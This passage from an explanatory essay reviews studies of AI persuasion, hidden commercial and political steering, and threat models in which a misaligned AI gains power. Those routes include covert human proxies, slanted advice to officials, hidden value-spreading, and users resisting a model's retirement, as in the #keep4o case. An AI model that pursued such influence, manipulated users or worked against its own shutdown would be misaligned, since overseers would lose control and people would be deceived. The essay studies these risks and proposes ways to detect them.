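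Giving the model personal information about the participant increased its persuasive effect by less than one point, similar to the result of the Zurich experiment on Reddit. A persona that has learned all about someone's life may therefore be more pleasant to talk to but only slightly more persuasive about politics.

The researchers also trained a reward model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. An AI hiding on other people's computers might be able to run a model that size on modest hardware, but the complete system wasn't small, because the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o.

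Models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. Across the project, 81% of their claims were accurate, but telling one version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* quotes a separate 2025 study in *Nature* that also found no substantial gain from misleading people.

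The contest with the experts supports the link between facts and persuasion. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and groups of persuaders who made more claims were generally more persuasive. Participants' sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A misaligned AI could therefore persuade people without lying, but if it did lie, they probably wouldn't notice.

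### Hidden persuasion

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and most sat through a whole argument on one subject. The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment didn't know they were being studied, but they had asked strangers to challenge their views. In the stories, the AI often has to influence people who never asked for an argument and mustn't notice they are getting one.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion over weeks of chatbot use. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was meant to do so briefly, at most once per conversation, and only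 when the subject came up naturally. Other users had an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, then a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The open conversation changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed it by 1 point, and the true figure for hidden persuasion could plausibly be zero. A more sensitive measure, combining three questions, showed a small hidden effect. On that measure, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the scale's range. This is close to the 13 points that AI achieved against the debaters, so the two studies' results on open persuasion are consistent.

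The hidden version mostly failed because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4% of conversations. Halfway through, the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% of users still never saw a mention. Those who did typically got about 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Even among people who received the hidden argument, the effect was about a fifth as large as in the open version.

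Compared with the control group, users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but they sent about as many messages.

The hidden and open versions differed in how much they argued as well as how openly, so the experiment can't show that concealment itself weakens persuasion. A pilot with the same service suggests that hidden persuasion needn't be weak. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions to describe it more favourably to some of them. The effect was roughly half that of the open conversation about basic income, and more than half of it remained three weeks later.

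In the other study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 keen readers chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. When an ordinary search page ranked those titles higher, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot promoted them without trying to hide it, 61.2% did. When a chatbot promoted them and tried to hide it, 40.7% did, and only about one in seven reported noticing any bias.

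Hidden steering therefore seems to work better when people bring the AI the decision it is trying to influence. It is also easier to steer people towards a particular novel than towards a new political opinion. Still, Friendlyface's managers ask it what to do, so its position is closer to that of an AI consulted about a decision than to that of a chatbot that can only discuss taxes once a user mentions them.

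*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes a similar argument using the example of a politician whose AI adviser has nearly always been right. The AI then claims that a longtime human aide is disloyal. The politician has no particular reason to check this claim rather than the AI's many surprising claims that were true, and the reports that confirm it come from the same AI. The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it with decisions this important. In the basic income experiment, people who trusted the chatbot more at the start seemed to change their opinions more, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

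False identities may matter less for persuasion than the stories suggest. When Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, it was equally persuasive with both groups. A fake persona might still get an AI into a conversation that it couldn't otherwise join.

### How long the effects last

Most of a change in opinion fades within months. In the 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. In Chen and colleagues' study, a little over half of the effect remained after five weeks. The contest with the experts had a later follow-up, after five to ten months. Among participants who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the fundraising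 experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

The decline doesn't seem to be steady. If 40% of an effect survived each month, ten months would leave

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

or about a hundredth of one percent. In fact about 15% of AI's effect was left. The figures come from different studies, but they suggest that opinions slip back quickly at first and that a small part of the change then stays.

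An AI companion could return to the subject before the effect wore off. As an invented example, suppose each monthly conversation added 13 points and 40% of the accumulated effect survived until the next one. The effect just after each conversation would level off at

13 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 22 points

It might also stay well below that if people got bored or had already heard the best arguments. Nobody has run this experiment with open conversations. The weekly surveys in the basic income study showed no sign of growth over eight weeks, but the hidden mentions were so rare that little could have accumulated.

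Outside experiments, people also hear opposing arguments. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the 2025 research, reports that AI was least effective in the highly polarised United States. When it tried to improve opinions of well-known national candidates, it persuaded only people who had opposed them. If both sides of a dispute had equally good AI, much of the effect might cancel out. However, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues that rival AIs might not correct each other, because they might collude or be unable to see each other's claims. A person who watched them argue might also side with the one they already trusted.

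### From opinions to actions

The AI persuasion methods that change opinions most are not necessarily the ones that get the most people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still added 16.2 points. A mixture of all the methods added 23.7 points.

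Opinions changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. An AI that had made itself popular might therefore find it fairly easy to get its admirers to do small things. Persuasion had less effect on harder tasks. When participants could raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, it added only 2.3 clicks on average, and that result depended heavily on one petition about child poverty.

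None of these experiments asked anyone to be loyal to an AI. Most people probably have no firm opinion about whether a particular system should be shut down, and unsettled opinions are usually easier to change. But people may be suspicious of an AI that argues for its own survival, because it has an obvious interest in the answer. Loyalty also has to last, even after bad news about the AI, whereas agreeing a little more with a housing policy requires no sacrifice. Researchers could have a chatbot ask some people to help keep it in service and others to help a charity, with the same real sacrifice required of both groups. Comparing their responses would reveal more about loyalty than further studies of policy opinions.

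### Is there a ceiling?

People disagree about whether AI could become far more persuasive than any human. The commentary on the 2025 research called AI "very good, but likely not superhuman". That judgement is now out of date for typed conversations, because AI has since beaten every group of humans it faced in the contest with the experts. But even AI that is more persuasive than a champion debater can't persuade everyone. About half of those who had opposed a policy still didn't support it after hearing from AI.

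Several findings suggest that AI persuasion has a fairly low ceiling. The 2025 project estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points, and that the best combination of model, training and instructions would reach 15.9 points. The newer models that beat the debaters averaged about 13 without special training in persuasion. Humans also evolved under constant pressure to persuade each other and resist persuasion, so AI may have less room for improvement here than in mathematics.

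Models can become more persuasive without getting larger, which is a reason to doubt that the ceiling is low. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, slightly more than the estimated gain from a hundred times as much computing power. The experiments also don't cover everything that persuasive people do. Cult leaders isolate their followers, apply social pressure and reshape what they want over years, and a 14-minute text chat with a stranger provides little evidence about whether an AI could do the same.

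A low ceiling on persuasion might not matter if an AI could reach enough people. Suppose an assistant has a million users. If 1% of them agree to an open conversation with a 21-point effect, the assistant changes about 2,100 votes. If it uses hidden persuasion with a 1-point effect on all of them, it changes about 10,000. The open method would change more votes only if more than about 5% of users agreed to it. That may be a lot to expect, since elections and voting made up only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026. But the true effect of hidden persuasion might be zero, and outside observers could detect such a campaign by comparing the chatbot's answers to the same questions over time.

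In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon considers AI unlikely to significantly shape election results in the near future and worries more about a slow loss of trust in institutions. The cost of finding an audience supports some of this scepticism. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that changing one voter's mind would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods, which is a useful saving but not a transformative one. They also judged that ordinary campaigns were much easier to expand, because it is hard to get people to talk to a political chatbot. An escaped AI with no users would face the same problem.

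## From supporters to power

Even a million supporters can give an AI power only if some of them make important decisions or matter a great deal to people who do. Protecting it from shutdown is easier, because the few people who can switch it off only have to find doing so more trouble than leaving it on. Nobody has tested either outcome in an experiment. The evidence consists of arguments, historical comparisons and one real campaign in which users defended a chatbot.

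### Helping a person rise

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a disagreement between its author and a friend. The friend saw power as something like an efficient market, where easy gains disappear quickly because everyone is looking for them. The friend also argued that a society can't be hacked in a minute the way a computer can, because people notice strange events, adapt and push back. The author replied that some people have taken over whole countries anyway, so an AI could choose one or more human proxies and help them do the same.

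One objection is that even dictators had to work around other powerful people. The author answers that Stalin could still get an atomic bomb built, and thinks that much power would be enough for an AI that needs infrastructure. Another objection is that successful dictators were lucky, as Lenin was when a war gave him his chance after years of failure. But an AI could also wait for a crisis, and it could back many proxies and concentrate on those who made progress. The author adds that conscious political ambition on this scale is rare in general but much less so among dictators, which suggests that it helps people gain power.

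Ambition probably does help a person gain power, but the odds can still be tiny. Suppose, as an invented example, that a country of 100 million people produces one dictator in a generation. If 10,000 of its people want to be dictator, and there is a 50% chance that the dictator will be one of them, then an ambitious person is about 5,000 times more likely than average to become dictator but still has only a one in 20,000 chance.

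Backing many proxies raises the chance of success, but also the chance of exposure. Suppose an AI helps 100 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of taking power and a 3% chance of revealing what the AI is doing. Then

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance that nobody talks = 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The AI could reduce the second problem by never telling its proxies about the plan. An ambitious politician who thought the AI was just an excellent assistant might not realize there was anything to reveal.

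A successful proxy might also stop listening to the AI. The conservative politicians who helped make Hitler chancellor in 1933 expected to control him. An AI would keep its hold on a ruler only while the ruler needed its help or feared losing it. In the discussion under the essay, one reader asks what an AI would do with such power if it still needed humans to run civilisation. Another answers that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up robot production, and then take over. On that account, the AI would need human support only until robots could replace its supporters.

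The essay also suggests that a misaligned AGI could take a shorter route to power by persuading the head of an AI company. Such people tend to expect AI to turn out well and are biased towards what they helped create. Persuading one of them would be extremely valuable because their companies' models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to huge numbers of users. However, the essay supports this idea mainly with impressions of particular executives, and AI companies also employ people to look for signs that a model is manipulating its users.

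One reader imagines an AI that is likeable but not especially clever. Several talented people become attached to it and do the planning themselves, while the AI acts as a trusted go-between for people who wouldn't otherwise cooperate. The reader admits that the young technical people who would be most useful seem fairly resistant to such attachment. Another reader expects AI to bring more people into the contest for power, which might spread power more evenly.

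### Groups that persuade themselves

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) considers how AI with no aims of its own could strengthen political and religious movements. The tools include programs that test which messages work, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader during a conversation. Movements would use them to win converts and to protect their own members against rival ideas.

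Kokotajlo expects fewer and stronger ideologies as a result, with fewer breakaway groups. Small advantages could matter because they compound. If a message spreads 10% better than its rivals in each round of sharing, then after 20 rounds its lead will have grown by a factor of

1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7

If the rivals adopt the same tool, the lead stops growing. Kokotajlo doubts that access would be equal, because large movements have more money and more data about what works.

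Kokotajlo makes these predictions in a post he labels speculation. He expects slow progress and improving defences, and gives only a 5% chance that the problem matters more than AI alignment. The main worry is that society would become somewhat worse at noticing and solving problems, including a misaligned AI.

These tools have a drawback for an AI with strange aims, because people use them to become more devoted to causes they already like. A movement to fill the world with paperclips would have to compete with religion, nationalism and every other cause that attracts people without help, and it would probably lose. The AI could attach its aim to a popular cause, much as Toddler Shoggoth offers different stories to different followers. But the followers would then expect it to deliver what they had joined for, and the more devoted they were to the cause, the angrier they might be if it didn't.

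### Spreading values in the open

An AI with unusual values might not need to take over anything to spread them. Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, points out that human tastes and customs change all the time, and that an eloquent newcomer could push them a little in its preferred direction. For example, a system that wants things to have red vertical stripes near the letter X could promote this by designing a flag, inventing slang or making videos. If it already talked to billions of people, it could speak as though every sensible person took its values for granted.

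Grace compares this with hiding and hoping to take over later. An AI with 1% of the world's influence might get something like 1% of the future. If q is its chance of taking over everything and f is the share it could secure openly, then, measured by expected share alone, it should prefer the open route whenever

f > q

An AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over would therefore do better with a lasting 1% share. Grace concedes that a small share could vanish at some point in a very long future, but notes that it could also grow.

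This argument is partly reassuring, since we could see an AI that campaigned openly. But Grace warns that many such attempts could change human values considerably before any AI was strong enough to take over. Some of the changes might be harmless, for example if people's symbols gradually acquired red stripes while people enjoyed talking to each other.

Developers make it harder for an AI to campaign openly for values they dislike. A model that announced an unwelcome goal would probably be retrained or lose its users, while one with a harmless goal, such as wanting red stripes, might survive as a curiosity. So the AIs that campaign openly will tend to have acceptable values, and the others will still have a reason to hide theirs. A model that slipped its values into billions of ordinary conversations would also be much harder to notice than one that campaigned openly.

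### Advice that people have good reason to follow

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, which gave the example of the politician's trusted AI adviser, argues that believing such an adviser will usually be in people's own interest. It therefore rejects the picture, common in stories about persuasive AI, of something like a salesman.

Military, scientific and economic advisers often exaggerate the importance of their own fields, and some have political biases. They influence governments without ruling them, because ministers hear from several advisers and can usually follow the argument. That is somewhat reassuring, but an AI adviser would have a wider reach than a human one. It might summarise the documents, brief the minister before the meeting and write up the result, while other copies did the same for the minister's colleagues and critics.

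Checking the advice would be harder than it sounds. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions for an office and slants ten of the answers. If officials thoroughly check a random 5% of them, their chance of catching even one slanted answer is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A slanted answer would look like an ordinary mistake. Officials could look for the slant more effectively by checking the most important decisions first, or by putting the same question to models from different companies. Comparing models works only if they don't share the slant and the officials can still judge which answer is better.

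This route requires less of the AI than any other described so far. The AI only has to do its job well and then abuse the trust it earns, without escaping, inventing people or leading a movement. Its power comes mostly from competence, since officials defer to it because doing so has worked before. Officials could also come to defer to an AI that never abused their trust, so the evidence is hard to interpret.

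### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

GPT-4o, the model that received the sycophantic update in April 2025, is the best real example of users defending an AI. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained in the model's retirement notice that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

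The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It retired the model on 13 February. Supporters disputed the figure's significance because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all.

GPT-4o's supporters tried to change OpenAI's mind by filling the live chat of a podcast featuring its chief executive, Sam Altman, cancelling subscriptions and holding a vigil outside the company's offices with hundreds of paper cranes. Some also tried to build their own replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. They used the version that OpenAI still offered to software developers, and trained their replacements on the original model's answers.

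The size of the campaign depends on what one counts. The figures below come from Quiroz-Gutierrez, Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), and *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese report that 量子位 published in October 2026.

| Group | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| People choosing GPT-4o each day before it was retired | 100,000, if ChatGPT had 100 million daily users |
| Signatures on the main petition by October 2026 | 23,930 |
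| Accounts posting under #keep4o, August 2025 to March 2026 | 6,270 |
| Signatures on a petition to release the weights for research | 472 |
| People at the February vigil | Just over 30 |

Even the largest of these groups is a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. The campaigners still won in August 2025, probably because keeping an old model for paying customers cost little and ended an embarrassing dispute. By February the campaign was larger and louder, but OpenAI no longer had much reason to give in. It had newer models that it considered adequate replacements, and it faced lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions.

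The reprieve also did not give GPT-4o's admirers control over how it ran. In September 2025 users noticed that ChatGPT sometimes passed emotional conversations to a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI confirmed this and called it a safety measure. The company could keep offering GPT-4o while deciding which conversations it handled.

The demand to release the weights matters most for loss of control, because other people could then run GPT-4o and OpenAI could never switch it off. Human supporters would have completed the second step of the influence scenario for the model. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights, or at least promise not to delete the model. According to 量子位, OpenAI hasn't responded. It plans to withdraw the remaining main versions of GPT-4o from its service for developers on 14 January 2027.

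A company can meet the more modest demand without losing control. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A stored model can't interact with anyone, and the company can decide later whether to run it again.

### Why the campaign shows attachment

The campaign can look like the model defending itself. In November 2025, VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* described this view. On this view, training had rewarded GPT-4o for pleasing people, pleased people used it more, and heavy users were more likely to campaign for it. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon saw the campaign as a sign of the model's faults and hoped the model would "die soon", but later apologised for the wording. Even if this view is right, GPT-4o needn't have intended anything, since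 people also go to great trouble to recover objects they love, such as an old teddy bear left at a hotel.

Users' posts fit this explanation. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described practical dependence on it. One person had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Others had made GPT-4o part of their creative work.

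Many also objected to how OpenAI had treated them. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Lai cautions that 31 posts are too few for a firm conclusion. More notice might have softened the protest, but it wouldn't have prevented it. In Wu's data, posting peaked around the February retirement, even though OpenAI had announced it two weeks in advance.

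Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% called for continued access to GPT-4o, and only 3.5% called for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to categorise the posts, and has so far checked only part of its work against other models and a human. The exact percentages may therefore change, but the group has varied complaints and no single programme.

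Supporters reject the idea that GPT-4o simply flattered them. The #keep4o community said in a press release that its members used the model as "a sophisticated cognitive prosthetic", and reported large benefits for disabled users. Its survey respondents probably already supported the campaign, so we can't tell from the results how common such benefits are. But the results do show that some of the dependence was practical, so it would be unkind and inaccurate to call every supporter a victim of manipulation.

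Neither Lai nor Wu studied the private conversations behind the posts, so they can't rule out that GPT-4o encouraged some people to campaign. Lopez's cases of users posting text written by their chatbots suggest that GPT-4o sometimes took part. To show that it had a plan, researchers would need to find it bringing up its own retirement without prompting, asking for help across many unrelated conversations, and pressing hardest on the users who could do most to save it, and nothing published so far shows this pattern.

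The campaign may have its most lasting effect on other models. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It retired the old model but gave its successors more of the warmth people had missed. This resembles how Grace partially spread its values, except that here users and a company did the spreading. If this happens with each new model, the traits people grow attached to will tend to survive, even if no AI tries to preserve them.

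### A wary public

Most people never joined a campaign like this, and many are uneasy about AI. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. An AI that openly sought political power would start with a suspicious public, and its rivals would have good reason to remind people of their suspicions.

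However, people can distrust AI in general and still like the assistant they use, just as many American voters dislike Congress but re-elect their own representative. A small group that cares intensely can also defeat a large one that hardly cares, at least while the dispute stays obscure. The August reprieve fits that pattern. A more useful survey would ask regular users whether they would accept losing their own assistant after a credible safety warning, and how much they would do to prevent it.

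### Losing influence without a schemer

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose power even if no AI seeks it. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. This need gives ordinary people some leverage even when they have no formal say. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people. The losses can reinforce each other, for example when companies that earn more from AI use the money to influence AI laws.

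People would still have votes and property, which they could use to stop power from shifting to AI, and AI might even help them understand what was happening. But each step in that shift would look sensible to whoever took it. A company that kept humans in every job might lose to one that didn't, and a government might fear its country falling behind its neighbours. Votes also protect people only while officials, courts and police respect the results. These are reasons to expect pressure to hand more power to AI, but they don't show that societies would fail to resist it. Societies have restricted profitable practices before, including child labour.

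From the outside, this kind of drift could look much like an AI gathering influence. In both cases, people hand over decisions, defend the systems they depend on and find it increasingly hard to go back. The following observations would help to tell the two apart.

| Observation | If people are drifting | If an AI is seeking influence |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits when the AI gets a new role | Usually the organisation that gave it the role | Sometimes only the AI |
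| Its advice about its own role | About as reliable as its other advice | Slanted towards keeping or extending the role |
| Its advice to customers with opposing interests | Favours each customer's own interests | Leans the same way for all of them |
| Its response when people take a task back | Helps with the handover | Helps less well than it could, or finds another way to stay involved |

No single row would be conclusive. A company might train its model to recommend itself, for example, so researchers would need to check whether the model kept doing so when it no longer brought in sales. The last row may be the easiest to test. Each year, an office could take back a few randomly chosen tasks from the AI, have it train the staff who took them over, and compare the results with those from its training on subjects where it had no role to lose. This would also keep some people able to do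 the work.

Drift could make deliberate influence-seeking easier. An AI that already advises ministers, screens their messages and runs the payroll doesn't need a popular movement. If it later acquired a misaligned aim, it would start with much of the access that Sable and Friendlyface had to work for.
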